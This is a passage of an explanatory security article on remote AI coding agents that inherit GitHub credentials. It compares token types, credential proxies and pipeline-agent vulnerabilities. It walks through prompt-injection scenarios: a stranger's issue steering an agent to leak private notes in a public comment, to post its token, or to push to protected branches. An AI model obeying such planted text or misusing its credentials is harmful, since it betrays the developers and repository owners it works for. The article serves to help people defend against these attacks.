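# Security risks of remote AI coding agents that hold a developer's GitHub access

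## What is a remote coding agent, and what access does it hold?

A remote coding agent is a language model that uses tools to edit and run code on a machine other than the developer's own. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent reads the project, changes files, runs the tests and proposes a change for review. Anthropic offers this as Claude Code cloud sessions, and GitHub offers it as Copilot cloud agent. A run in Mistral's *Sessions* has the same parts: a sandbox for the task, the loop the model works in, and the branch or pull request that remains afterwards.

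The agent needs access to GitHub, the site that stores the project, to fetch the code and return the result. It uses an inherited credential, a token or key issued to a person or an automated job, which gives the agent the same authority as that person or job. The security problems arise when an agent with this authority handles text or code that other people wrote.

### Some Git and GitHub terms

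A repository is a project's folder of files and the record of changes to them. A clone is a copy of a repository on another machine. As GitHub defines it, the copy stays connected to the original, so its holder can push changes back. A commit is one recorded change, and a branch is a parallel version of the repository where people can commit changes without affecting the main version. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the main version, and the repository's maintainers accept or reject it. An issue is a suggestion, task or question attached to the repository. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository.

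In continuous integration (CI), a server automatically builds and tests a project when somebody commits a change. GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file that lists what to run and on which event, and a machine called a runner carries it out. A token is a string of characters that a program presents to GitHub in place of a password. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the programs inside it can touch. A remote coding agent's sandbox is usually a virtual machine (VM) in a data centre.

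### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a Claude Code cloud session to fix a login form. The table follows the steps in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* and adds the points where a credential is used and where other people's text or code can enter.

| Step | Credential in use | Text or code from other people |
|---|---|---|
| The developer connects GitHub | The developer approves access or hands over a token | None |
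| A fresh VM starts | None | Software saved from an earlier setup, if there was one |
| The VM clones the repository | GitHub credential, for reading | Every file that contributors have added |
| A setup script installs dependencies | None, for public packages | Package code, which can run during installation |
| The model reads files and runs commands | GitHub credential, when the agent reads issues or posts comments | Issues, comments, package documentation, command output |
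| The agent pushes a branch | GitHub credential, for writing | None new |
| A pull request opens | GitHub credential, for writing | Review comments, once people reply |
| Automated checks run | The workflow's own token and secrets | Error messages, if the agent reads them back |

Connecting a GitHub account often grants more access than the task needs. If a developer connects through the browser, their sessions can clone any public repository but can work in a private one only if its owner has installed Anthropic's GitHub app. If the developer connects from the terminal, they send Anthropic the token that GitHub's command-line tool already holds. Their sessions can then access every repository that token opens, even if the task involves only one.

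The clone contains configuration as well as source code. The configuration listed in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* includes CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that the agent loads as guidance from the project's owner. It also includes hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session, and settings for MCP servers, which are programs that give the model more tools. Anyone who gets a change to these files merged can therefore influence how the agent behaves.

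Dependencies are the outside packages the project uses. The setup script that installs them runs with full administrator rights on the VM before Claude Code starts. If setup finishes within about five minutes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk and uses it to start later sessions for roughly seven days. A new session can therefore start with anything a package left on the disk during an earlier setup.

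The model then works in a loop. It reads some files and requests a command, the VM runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action based on that output. Cloud sessions don't offer the manual mode, in which the developer approves each action. In "Accept edits" mode, the agent edits files and pushes a branch without stopping. In "Auto" mode, a classifier, rather than the developer, reviews the agent's actions. In "Plan" mode, the developer approves an approach before the agent changes any files. The agent can also read issues and post comments on GitHub. A credential proxy outside the VM adds the real token to those requests, so the token never enters the VM.

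Vendors place different limits on what an agent can push. Anthropic's proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but it does not limit which branches a push can update, so the repository's owner has to set that limit on GitHub. Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch, and GitHub requires a person to review and merge the agent's pull requests.

The automated checks bring in a second credential. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot cloud agent has no access to GitHub Actions secrets while it works, but the checks run code that the agent has just written, and a workflow may hold those secrets. By default, GitHub therefore doesn't run workflows on a Copilot pull request until someone with write access approves them. An administrator can turn off this requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository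 or read the secrets. Khan points out in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that GitHub runs these workflows in a privileged context and relies on the manual approval alone to contain the danger. A reviewer who approves them without reading the changes removes that protection.

### Cloud sessions and pipeline agents

The login task is a cloud session that a developer started, and it uses that developer's connection to GitHub. It reads the developer's request, the repository, and whatever issues and comments the task leads it to. Bitrise, a company that runs build machines for app developers, says that with its GitHub integration on, the agent can pull, push and open pull requests "as you". When a Claude Code session answers review comments, its replies also appear under the developer's username, labeled as coming from Claude Code. Anthropic cautions that such a reply can trigger other automation,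 since some projects deploy infrastructure when a specific comment appears on a pull request.

A pipeline agent runs inside a build runner and starts when something happens in the repository, such as a new issue or pull request. A maintainer writes the workflow in advance and need not be present when it runs. The agent acts with the workflow's permissions, and much of what it reads comes from whoever triggered the event.

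*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simplified from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When anyone opens an issue, the workflow copies the issue's title and body into a prompt and asks the agent to choose labels. A setting that could restrict who can start the agent is set to allow everyone. A second job takes the agent's answer and applies the labels. A stranger's text may therefore steer the agent's use of tools, or it may shape the answer, which the second job treats as trustworthy.

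Many AI-assisted workflows let an outsider's text reach an agent or a later script. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable components for such workflows and found that 21 had explicit controls on who could invoke them. Their analysis tool flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities of this kind in 13,392 workflows, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable. These figures don't measure how often a model obeys an outsider's text, and they cover pipeline agents, so they can't be used to estimate the risk for cloud sessions.

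Some products fall between the two kinds. The machine's location doesn't show which kind an agent is, because the Copilot sessions that developers start also run on GitHub Actions, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* explains that automations start on a schedule or an event, like a pipeline agent, but GitHub attributes their work to the person who set them up. They run only in private and internal repositories, and by default they ignore events from users without write access. Since August 2026, a comment can also start one, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). Claude Code has a comparable feature, "Auto-fix". Once a developer switches it on, other people's actions prompt the work, because the session watches a pull request and responds to failed checks and review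 comments as they arrive.

### What isolation protects

The VM keeps the agent's commands away from the laptop, with its personal files, saved passwords and unrelated projects. It also separates one session from another. If a bad package damages the machine, the developer can abandon the session and start again. (An organisation that hosts the sessions on its own servers has to provide this separation itself.)

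None of this helps with changes on GitHub. If the agent overwrites a branch or posts a private file in a public comment, throwing the VM away does not undo it. "Access and credentials apply where the tools run," according to the security guidance for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Moving the tools to the cloud changes which local files they can touch, but the repositories they can reach still depend on the credential and on the limits the service places around it.

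Keeping the token out of the VM solves only part of the problem, because an agent doesn't need to see the token if something else will push for it on request. Security engineers call a program with legitimate authority a "confused deputy" when someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them.

### Who might attack

The attacker who needs the least access is an outsider with a GitHub account. On a public repository, this person can open an issue or propose a pull request, which may be enough to put text in front of an agent. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with roughly this much access, who cannot change workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets. GitHub partly blocks this attack on Copilot by never showing the agent comments from users without write access, but that rule applies to comments. GitHub lists hidden messages in issues assigned to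 Copilot as a separate risk and filters out the invisible text. Visible instructions can still reach the agent if a maintainer assigns an issue without reading it closely.

A contributor with limited access is harder to filter out. Someone who can push to ordinary branches but not to the protected main branch still has write access, so a rule that trusts users with write access lets their comments reach the agent. If reviewers merge their changes, the contributor can also place text in files that every later session will clone.

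A dependency may come from someone with no connection to the repository. Its code runs on the VM, and the model reads its documentation and error messages. GitHub already guards against untrusted dependencies in Dependabot, its tool for automatic dependency updates, by resolving packages in an isolated environment without repository secrets. Khan explains that this is because the incoming code may have been compromised.

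### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Suppose the developer in the login form example has attached two repositories to the session, the public app and a private one with planning notes. A stranger opens an issue in the public repository. It describes a real bug and ends by asking whoever works on it to reply with the name of the mascot in the planning notes. The agent reads the issue, looks up the notes and posts a comment saying that the mascot is a penguin named Otto. This leak does no harm, but the stranger has learned something from a private file they had no access to.

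This attack is called prompt injection. It places text in material that the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that the attack works because the developer's request and the stranger's issue reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell from their origin which instructions to follow. The agent might also have ignored the stranger's instruction, since the same model can respond differently from one run to the next. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes this kind of attack on the user from jailbreaking, in which the user directly tricks a model into saying something that would embarrass its maker.

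Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities combined in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the example, the planning notes are the private data, the issue is the untrusted content, and the public comment is the way out. If the developer had left the planning notes out of the session, the stranger's request would have exposed nothing private. Willison gives a similar example, in which GitHub's official MCP server provided all three capabilities because it could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests.

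The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker could also write an issue that steers the agent into weakening the login check. This attack would need only the write access that the agent holds for its ordinary work, not private data or a channel for sending it out.

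## How far does an inherited GitHub credential reach?

An agent that follows a stranger's instruction is still limited by its credential and the service it runs on. The credential determines which repositories the agent can open, what it can do in them and for how long. GitHub issues several kinds of credential, and which one the agent holds can determine whether a hijacked session endangers one project or everything the developer works on.

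A credential that belongs to a person can't do more than that person can. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token has its owner's access, minus whatever its settings exclude. For example, a developer who doesn't own an organisation (GitHub's term for a shared account that holds a team's repositories) can't create a token that administers it. This limit helps less when the developer is senior, because the agent may then inherit access to most of the company's code.

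### Eight credentials compared

Outside programs connect to GitHub as OAuth apps or GitHub Apps. An OAuth app acts as a user after that user approves it. A GitHub App can do this too, but an account's owner can also install it on chosen repositories, where it acts under its own name. GitHub lists nine types of credential. Eight give access to repositories, and the ninth, the refresh token, only replaces an expired GitHub App user token.

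| Credential | Repositories | Permissions | Lifetime | Renewal | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | All that its owner can open | Broad scopes | Optional expiry date | The owner makes a new one | The owner deletes it |
| Fine-grained personal access token | All or some of one account's repositories | Separate settings for code, issues and so on | 1 to 366 days, or no expiry | The owner makes a new one | The owner or an organisation owner revokes it |
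| OAuth token | All that the user can open, where the organisation allows the app | Broad scopes | No expiry | Not needed | The user withdraws approval of the app |
| GitHub App user token | Those that both the user and the app can open | The overlap of the user's and the app's permissions | 8 hours by default | A refresh token, valid for 6 months | The user withdraws approval of the app |
| Installation token | Those in the app's installation, or fewer | The app's permissions, or fewer | 1 hour | The app requests another | The app revokes it, or an owner uninstalls the app |
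| Workflow GITHUB_TOKEN | The workflow's own | Those the workflow and repository settings grant | One job, up to 6 hours on GitHub's runners and 24 on others | GitHub issues one for each job | It ends with the job; nobody can revoke it by hand |
| Deploy key | One | Reading code, and writing if an administrator allows it | No expiry | Not needed | A repository administrator deletes it |
| SSH key | All that its owner can open | Cloning and pushing, as the owner | No expiry | Not needed | The owner deletes it |

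GitHub also revokes personal access tokens and OAuth tokens after a year without use, or when somebody pushes one to a public repository.

A developer creates personal access tokens by hand. A classic token covers the developer's own repositories and every repository they can open in their organisations. With a fine-grained token, the developer chooses one account and can then select particular repositories in it. The permissions are separate too, so a token can change code without being able to change the repository's settings. (Every fine-grained token can still read all public repositories.)

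GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but a developer can't use one to contribute to a public project they don't belong to, or to a repository where they are an outside collaborator. A single token also can't cover two organisations. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) listed these gaps, and they are still open. A volunteer who wants an agent to work directly on somebody else's open-source project may therefore need a classic token. The `public_repo` scope would keep that token out of private repositories, but it would still allow changes to every public repository the volunteer can write to.

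Fine-grained tokens can also last a long time. Organisations limit them to 366 days by default, but in 2024 GitHub introduced tokens with no expiry date for personal projects (*New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs*). Developers had said they needed these before they could give up classic tokens.

A GitHub App can keep its access indefinitely by renewing its short-lived user token. When GitHub (2020) introduced token expiry, each renewal gave the app a new eight-hour token and a new six-month refresh token. The eight-hour limit therefore mainly helps when a thief steals the current token but can't renew it. An app's owner can also turn expiry off, although GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* advises against this.

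An app obtains installation tokens by proving its identity with a private key. It can request a token limited to certain repositories and some of its permissions. If the request doesn't specify any repositories, GitHub issues a token for every repository in the installation. A service whose app is installed on forty repositories can therefore limit each agent to one, but only if its engineers build it to request restricted tokens.

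In GitHub Actions, a workflow can use GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub describes as an installation token for the repository that contains the workflow. A pipeline agent that uses only this token can therefore reach fewer repositories than a cloud session with a developer's OAuth token, although outsiders can usually get text to the pipeline agent more easily. A maintainer removes this limit by giving the workflow a broad personal access token, perhaps because a job needs access to a second repository.

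### Why an OAuth token opens so much

OAuth apps ask for permissions in bundles called scopes. A scope determines what an app can do, but it doesn't let the user choose which repositories the app can access.

An OAuth app that needs to read even one private repository must request the `repo` scope. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines this as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. No scope grants read-only access to private code. GitHub cites this limitation as a reason to build a GitHub App instead, which can request read-only access to the contents of chosen repositories.

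The `repo` scope gives an app access to a repository's code and also lets it manage the repository's collaborators and its webhooks, which are messages that GitHub sends to another server when something happens. It also covers some of an organisation's resources, such as projects and team memberships. Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, `delete_repo`, and changing workflow files requires another. However, an app can commit a workflow file without that scope if an identical file already exists at the same path on another branch of the repository.

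Which repositories an OAuth token can reach depends on its user's own access. According to GitHub, the token loses access to a repository when the user does. It also gains access to new repositories as the user does, within organisations that allow the app. An app that a developer approved two years ago may therefore have access to projects that didn't exist at the time.

GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, receives an OAuth token when a developer logs in through the browser. Suominen (2026) notes in *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI* that this token doesn't expire and that revoking it signs out every machine on which the developer logged in this way. A developer can give `gh` a classic token instead, but Suominen found that the token needs the `repo` scope for all of the tool's features to work. A classic token would therefore make it easier to revoke access on one machine, but it wouldn't reduce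 the number of repositories the token can reach.

### What organisations can restrict

An organisation can restrict OAuth apps, so that members must ask an owner to approve an app before it can access the organisation's repositories. But the owner approves the app for the whole organisation, and the app can then use a member's token to reach everything there that the member can access and the token's scope allows.

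Organisation owners have more control over fine-grained tokens than over classic ones. They can see and revoke individual fine-grained tokens and require approval for each one. A token awaiting approval can read only public resources. Owners can't see members' classic tokens, but they can block all classic tokens from the organisation. Whoever installs a GitHub App chooses which repositories it can access. A repository administrator who isn't an organisation owner can install an app unless it also asks for organisation permissions.

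Single sign-on (SSO) makes members log in through their employer's identity system. Where an organisation enforces SSO, a classic token or SSH key can't access its repositories until the developer authorises that credential for the organisation. A token made for a hobby project therefore won't give access to company code by accident.

SSO is a weaker check on apps. If a user approves an OAuth app or a GitHub App while logged in through SSO, GitHub authorises the app's token for the organisation automatically. GitHub's settings pages don't show these authorisations, and owners can't directly withdraw them for individual app tokens. Since August 2026, though, administrators have been able to revoke one type of a user's credentials without cancelling the rest, according to Private DevOps' *GitHub credential revocation by token type*.

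Approval and SSO control whether a token can access an organisation. If all of a developer's repositories belong to one organisation, an OAuth token that passes both checks can still access all of them. To limit the token to the one repository a task needs, the organisation would have to remove the developer's own access to the others.

### Two ways to connect Claude Code

Claude Code's cloud sessions can use either the Claude GitHub App or the developer's existing `gh` login. With the app, sessions can reach only the private repositories included in the app's installation, which an organisation owner may have to approve. GitHub similarly limits GitHub App user tokens to accounts that have installed the app.

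The `/web-setup` command shares the developer's `gh` login. It asks for confirmation before sending the token to Anthropic, which keeps it until the developer removes it. The command doesn't need the Claude GitHub App, and the GitHub organisation's owners may have nothing new to approve, because `gh` already had access. If the developer had already connected through the browser, `/web-setup` replaces that connection after a warning, which can give the agent access to many more repositories. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic hides the command unless an owner of the company's Claude organisation turns on Quick setup.

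Anthropic narrows this access further within each session. Its proxy forwards requests to GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session, so a request about any other repository fails, even if the token would have allowed it. This restricts what an attacker can do by steering the agent. However, the limit relies on Anthropic's proxy, while GitHub itself enforces the repository list of an installed app. The limit also applies only to requests that go through the proxy, so it wouldn't restrict somebody who obtained the token and used it elsewhere.

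Anthropic has changed its description of which repositories a browser session can reach. An earlier guide, *Use Claude Code on the web*, said that sessions could reach any repository visible to the connected account, whichever connection method was used, and warned against treating installation of the app as an access control for sessions. The current instructions say that sessions can reach only those private repositories included in the app's installation. A team that relies on this limit can test it by trying to open a private repository outside the installation.

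Leaving a sensitive repository off the app's repository list doesn't stop a developer from sending its code to a cloud session. If a developer runs `claude --cloud` in a local copy of a GitHub repository that doesn't have the app, Claude Code uploads the local copy instead of cloning from GitHub. The upload normally includes the history of every branch and uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks, although on some systems Claude Code leaves out changes to files whose names suggest they contain credentials.

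### Counting repository-hours

Suppose a developer can open 40 private repositories and has a one-hour task that needs only one of them. A rough way to compare credentials for this task is to multiply the number of repositories each credential opens by the number of hours it stays valid.

| Credential | Calculation | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day token for all 40 repositories | 40 × 90 × 24 | 86,400 |
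| 90-day token for one repository | 1 × 90 × 24 | 2,160 |
| One-hour token for all 40 repositories | 40 × 1 | 40 |
| Eight-hour token for one repository | 1 × 8 | 8 |
| One-hour token for one repository | 1 × 1 | 1 |

The task needs access to one repository for one hour, or one repository-hour. A 90-day token that opens all 40 repositories allows 86,400. The developer doesn't need the other 86,399, and they give a thief more access. An OAuth token has no expiry date, so its total isn't fixed. If it opened the same 40 repositories for a year, the total would be 350,400 repository-hours.

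These totals don't measure harm. The one-hour token for all 40 repositories has a much lower total than the 90-day token for one, but losing it could be worse, because a thief with a script might copy all 40 repositories within the hour. The 90-day token would only ever expose one. Cutting the total by a factor of 86,400 also doesn't reduce the likelihood of an attack by the same factor.

The count also gives every repository equal weight, though one of the 40 might contain the company's payment system and another slides from an old conference. It ignores permissions, although an hour of write access to software that customers install could do more damage than 90 days of read access. Access to one repository can also open up other systems, for example if somebody has left a password in its files.

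A token's lifetime can understate how long an attacker keeps access. An eight-hour task needs about eight one-hour installation tokens, and if the service renews them automatically, an attacker who has steered the agent can use them for the whole task. If a token has permission to add SSH keys, an attacker can also use it to create a credential that outlasts it. When an organisation owner revokes a fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with it keep working.

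### Acting as the developer or as an app

The credential also determines whose name GitHub attaches to the agent's work. If the agent uses an OAuth token, GitHub records the user and doesn't show that an app was involved. If it uses a GitHub App user token, GitHub shows that the app acted on the user's behalf. If it uses an installation token, GitHub attributes the work to the app's own bot account.

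If a developer has shared an OAuth token with an agent and a strange change to the login code appears under the developer's name, the team can't tell from the name whether the developer, the agent or a thief pushed it. Claude Code makes its own work easier to recognise by adding a session link to its commits and pull requests. But the developer can turn the link off, and a thief using the token elsewhere would have no reason to add one.

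When the agent has its own identity as a GitHub App, the organisation can remove the app from one repository or uninstall it entirely without affecting the developer's own access. A shared `gh` token doesn't allow this. If the developer disconnects GitHub from their Claude account, Anthropic deletes its copy of the token, but the token still works. Revoking the token on GitHub disables it everywhere, including on the developer's own machines.

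Some teams give automation its own identity with a machine user, which is an ordinary GitHub account that a program uses. The team has to protect the account's password, and the account takes up a paid seat on GitHub Enterprise. A GitHub App's bot account has no password and needs no seat. The app also stays installed when the person who set it up leaves the organisation, so automation keeps running, but somebody else has to remember that the app is there.

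A separate identity can create a new problem, because an installation token isn't limited by the rights of the person instructing the agent. If the app can open all 40 repositories, an intern who can open only three might ask the agent to summarise one of the other 37. Unless the service checks the intern's own access, the agent could become a confused deputy without any prompt injection. A GitHub App user token prevents this because it gives access only to repositories that both the intern and the app can reach. GitHub still records the app's involvement, so this token suits a cloud session that one developer starts. An installation token for a single repository is usually better for a pipeline agent, which may start when a stranger opens an issue.

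## Does keeping the credential outside the environment make it safe?

A thief who copies a developer's OAuth token can use it from any computer until someone revokes it. If the token never enters the agent's machine, nothing running there can copy it. But the agent still has to push code and post comments with that token, so an attacker who steers the agent can use it too. How much this protects the developer depends on what the service holding the token checks before adding it to a request, and on whether another copy of the token has reached the machine.

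### Where a credential can sit on the machine

A program can normally read whatever the user who started it can read. If all the agent's commands run under one user account, a test script from an outside package can find a token as easily as the agent can.

| Place | What can read or use the credential | How long it stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The program that holds it and the programs it starts | Until those programs end |
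| A parent process's environment | On Linux, other programs run by the same user, and the administrator | Until the parent process ends |
| Git configuration file | Any program that can read the file | Until something deletes it |
| Credential helper | Any program that can run the helper | As long as the helper can supply a token |
| Forwarded SSH agent | Any program that can reach its connection, which can use the key but not copy it | Until the connection closes |
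| Logs and transcripts | Anyone who can open them | As long as the service keeps them |
| Saved machine image | Every session that starts from the image | Until someone replaces the image |

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and passes on to any programs it starts. In a Claude Code cloud session, Anthropic puts the values from the environment's settings into ordinary environment variables, and any command the agent runs can read nearly all of them.

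Removing the token from the agent's own environment variables may not stop the agent from reading it. The documentation of derio-net, a personal project that runs Claude Code in a container, describes a setup that keeps the token in the environment of the container's first process. A small script reads it from there whenever Git needs it, so the token is never written to disk and other users on the machine can't see it. But the script works only because the first process and the agent run as the same user, so any other command the agent runs could read the token too.

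That script is a credential helper, a program that Git calls when it needs a password or token. A helper can fetch a short-lived token each time instead of keeping one in a file. But it can also give the token to any other program that calls it.

An SSH agent is a small program, unrelated to AI, that holds a developer's private key and uses it to sign login requests. If the developer forwards the agent to a remote machine, programs on that machine can send it requests over the connection. They never receive the key, but they can log in to GitHub as the developer while the connection is open.

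Tokens also end up in logs by accident. For example, a failing test might print all its environment variables, and in a cloud session that output goes into the conversation with the model. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run `echo $GH_TOKEN` to find out whether a session holds a real token or a placeholder. If the token is real, this check prints it into the conversation. A safer command would compare the value with the expected placeholder and print only "yes" or "no".

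A credential mistakenly saved in a disk image can reach many sessions. If a setup script logs in to a service and leaves a token in a file, Anthropic's disk snapshot keeps that file, and later sessions start with it for about a week. The problem lasts longer for companies that build their own images. Anthropic warns that a credential in a shared image is available to every session that runs from it, no matter who started the session.

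### The token that actions/checkout leaves behind

Pipeline agents often have a token on disk because of actions/checkout, the standard GitHub Actions step for cloning a repository. The step uses the workflow's token to clone the code, then saves the token so that later steps can fetch and push without logging in again. The `persist-credentials` setting controls this and is on by default. The step deletes the token when the job ends.

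Until then, any later step can read the token and use it to push commits or call GitHub's API, as actsense's *Unsafe Checkout* explains. When an agent runs in a pipeline job, it is usually one of those later steps, so a maintainer may give it a working token without realising it.

Older versions of actions/checkout wrote the token to `.git/config`, a file inside the project folder. sisaku-security's *Case 06* describes how a workflow that uploaded the whole folder as a build artifact, a downloadable package of files, could leak the token to people outside the job. A GITHUB_TOKEN stops working when its job ends, so a thief would have to use it before then. If the maintainer had given the step a personal access token instead, that token would keep working after the job.

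Version 6 of actions/checkout moved the token into a separate file in the runner's temporary directory, according to its release notes. The code change, *Persist creds to a separate file*, leaves an entry in `.git/config` that makes Git load that file. The token is no longer in the project folder, so an upload of the folder should not include it. But `git push` still works without any change to the workflow, so a hijacked agent in the same job can still push. It can also follow the entry to the file and read the token.

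A maintainer has to set `persist-credentials` to false to remove the token. Libre-Chip, which keeps its own copy of actions/checkout, reversed the default, so the token stays only if a workflow sets the option to true. Neither choice helps if the workflow passes the same token to the agent as an environment variable.

### One push and one API call through a proxy

A credential proxy keeps the real token on another machine. Suppose the agent in a Claude Code cloud session has fixed the login form and committed the change to a branch called `fix-login`. The push then goes through four steps:

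1. The agent runs `git push`. Git sends the request to the proxy with a substitute credential that Anthropic made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the substitute and checks that it allows this kind of push.
3. The proxy replaces the substitute with the developer's GitHub token.
4. The proxy forwards the push to GitHub, which applies its own rules for that user and branch.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced cloud sessions, introduced this arrangement. The developer's token and the keys for signing commits stay outside the sandbox.

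The agent opens pull requests through GitHub's API. The `gh` tool won't send a request without a token, so Anthropic sets `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the placeholder `proxy-injected`, which the tool includes in its request. The proxy checks that the repository is attached to the session, replaces the placeholder with the real token, and sends the request on. An attacker who copied the placeholder would gain nothing, because GitHub doesn't accept it.

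If a company builds its own proxy, the proxy can't add a token to traffic it merely passes along, because programs encrypt their traffic to GitHub. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the proxy has to decrypt each request, add the token and re-encrypt the request, and the agent's machine has to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. The guide's alternative is to give the agent a tool, such as an MCP server, that takes a Git command and makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. This avoids decrypting traffic, but a company may have to write a separate tool for each service.

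### Three proxies compared

Google's Gemini managed agents and NVIDIA's OpenShell also use a proxy to keep the real token away from the agent. Google runs its managed agents in its own cloud, while OpenShell is software for running agents in sandboxes. The three proxies differ most in what they check. The Gemini and OpenShell columns describe published example configurations, so another team's settings could be stricter or looser.

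| | Anthropic's GitHub proxy | Gemini example | OpenShell example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's machine holds | A substitute Git credential and a fixed placeholder | A dummy token | A placeholder for each credential |
| What the proxy checks | The substitute, the repository and the kind of push | The website's domain | The program, the website and the path |
| Repositories within reach | Those attached to the session | All that the token opens | One for pushes, but more through GraphQL queries |
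| Limit on which branch a push updates | None | None | None |

*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the Gemini example. The agent's machine gives `gh` a dummy token, and the proxy puts the real one into requests to `github.com` and `api.github.com`. The proxy's rules name only the domain, so requests about the login form and the payroll system would both receive the token, and only the token's own settings would stop the payroll request. Schmid therefore recommends a fine-grained token for selected repositories. With a classic token, the agent couldn't read it but could use it on every repository the developer can open.

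Schmid's second example reuses the agent's machine for later tasks so that `gh` doesn't have to be reinstalled. Each new task inherits the same files and the same rule for adding the token, so a malicious program that survives from an earlier task can send authenticated requests during the next one.

NVIDIA's *Providers* describes two separate checks that OpenShell makes. A network policy has to allow both the program that sends the request and the destination. The credential also has to be bound to that destination. OpenShell's built-in GitHub settings bind the token to `github.com` and `api.github.com`. If the agent sends the placeholder to any other site, the proxy rejects the request, even if the network policy allows the site. The proxy also rejects unrecognised or expired placeholders.

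The token's safety depends on where in a request the proxy substitutes it for the placeholder. By default, OpenShell does this in headers and web addresses but not in the request body. A team can turn on body substitution for services that need it, but doing so for GitHub's API would be dangerous because a stranger could open an issue asking the agent to post the value of `GH_TOKEN` as a comment. The agent would send only the placeholder, but the proxy could then replace it with the real token in a public comment. OpenShell also leaves responses unchanged, so the agent would see the token if a service repeated it in a reply.

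### Why GraphQL is hard to restrict

GitHub has two APIs, REST and GraphQL. The web address of a REST request usually includes the repository's name. GraphQL requests all go to the same address, and the repository's name is inside the message. A proxy that looks only at addresses can therefore limit REST requests to one repository, but not GraphQL requests.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* loosens OpenShell's default policy. The default lets the agent read from GitHub but not write, so the agent's first push fails at the proxy. The tutorial's policy allows pushes to one repository and all REST requests under that repository's address. It also allows all GraphQL queries, which read data. With the classic token the tutorial uses, these queries could read any private repository the developer can open.

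The same policy blocks the GraphQL request that changes branch protection, GitHub's rules about who may change an important branch. But it allows every REST request to addresses under the repository, including requests that change those rules. If the token belongs to a repository administrator, a hijacked agent could still remove the protection.

Anthropic avoids these problems by rejecting all GraphQL requests. As a result, common commands that use GraphQL, such as `gh pr` and `gh issue`, fail. The agent has to send REST requests with `gh api` instead, and it can't use features that exist only in GraphQL, such as GitHub's current project boards.

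The proxy's other limits also affect harmless requests. The proxy blocks source archive downloads from repositories that aren't attached to the session, even public ones. The agent can still fetch individual files from public repositories by another route if the environment's network settings allow it.

### Anthropic's branch check

When Anthropic announced cloud sessions in October 2025, its proxy checked more than it does now. It examined the contents of each Git request, and Anthropic gave the example of restricting pushes to the configured branch. In July 2026, Anthropic still stated in its documentation that `git push` worked only for the session's current working branch.

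Anthropic now states in its documentation that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, though it still rejects tags and branch deletions. A team that relied on the 2025 announcement would therefore be less protected than it thinks.

In the login form example, the agent is supposed to push to `fix-login`. Under the 2025 design, the proxy would have blocked a hijacked agent from pushing directly to the main branch. Now the push reaches GitHub, and it succeeds if the developer has permission to push to main and no GitHub rule prevents it. GitHub still limits Copilot cloud agent to a single branch and doesn't let it run `git push` itself.

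All these descriptions come from the companies that built the proxies. They explain what each proxy should do, but they aren't independent tests of whether an attacker can get around it.

### The confused deputy behind the proxy

Hiding the token doesn't stop the attack with the penguin named Otto. When the agent posts the mascot's name, the request comes from a genuine session, concerns an attached repository and does something the proxy allows, so the proxy adds the token and GitHub publishes the comment. The agent is a confused deputy because it has permission to post the comment and the stranger's instructions led it to use that permission. The proxy can identify the repository but can't detect that the idea for the comment came from a stranger.

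A malicious package that runs on the VM during a test can call `git push` just as the agent does, without having to manipulate the model, and the proxy will add the token. OpenShell can allow only certain programs, such as Git, to make requests, but a malicious package may be able to start Git itself.

The proxy still reduces what the attacker can reach. A stolen OAuth token would expose all 40 of the developer's private repositories until somebody revoked it. An attacker who can only steer the agent through Anthropic's proxy is limited to the attached repository and loses access when the session ends. The developer also has no stolen token to revoke after an attack, but still has to find and undo any changes.

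The proxy protects the token from theft, but an attacker who compromises code in the sandbox can still damage the attached repository. The attacker may also be able to trigger other automation, such as a deployment that starts when the developer's account posts a comment. The deployment system then acts as a second confused deputy, with its own credentials. Anthropic therefore overstated the protection in its 2025 announcement when it wrote that even if code in the sandbox is compromised, "the user is kept safe from further harm." In its more cautious deployment guide, Anthropic advises making sure that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed website can't use the site to send data out or trigger other requests.

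Anthropic's network secrets have the same weakness. A network secret is a key for another service, such as a company's customer database. A proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the VM, so the agent can't see it, but every session in the environment can use it, whoever started the session. If an administrator adds the database key to an environment that the whole company shares, an intern could ask an agent to fetch customer records that the intern has no permission to open. Adding the key also lets sessions connect to that service even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block it.

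A proxy with narrower rules allows less misuse. It could allow only reads, or only pushes to one branch, and log every request for investigators. But it can't distinguish a good change to the login code from one that weakens the password check. Both arrive as ordinary pushes to an allowed branch, so somebody still has to review the code.

### How the token gets back onto the machine

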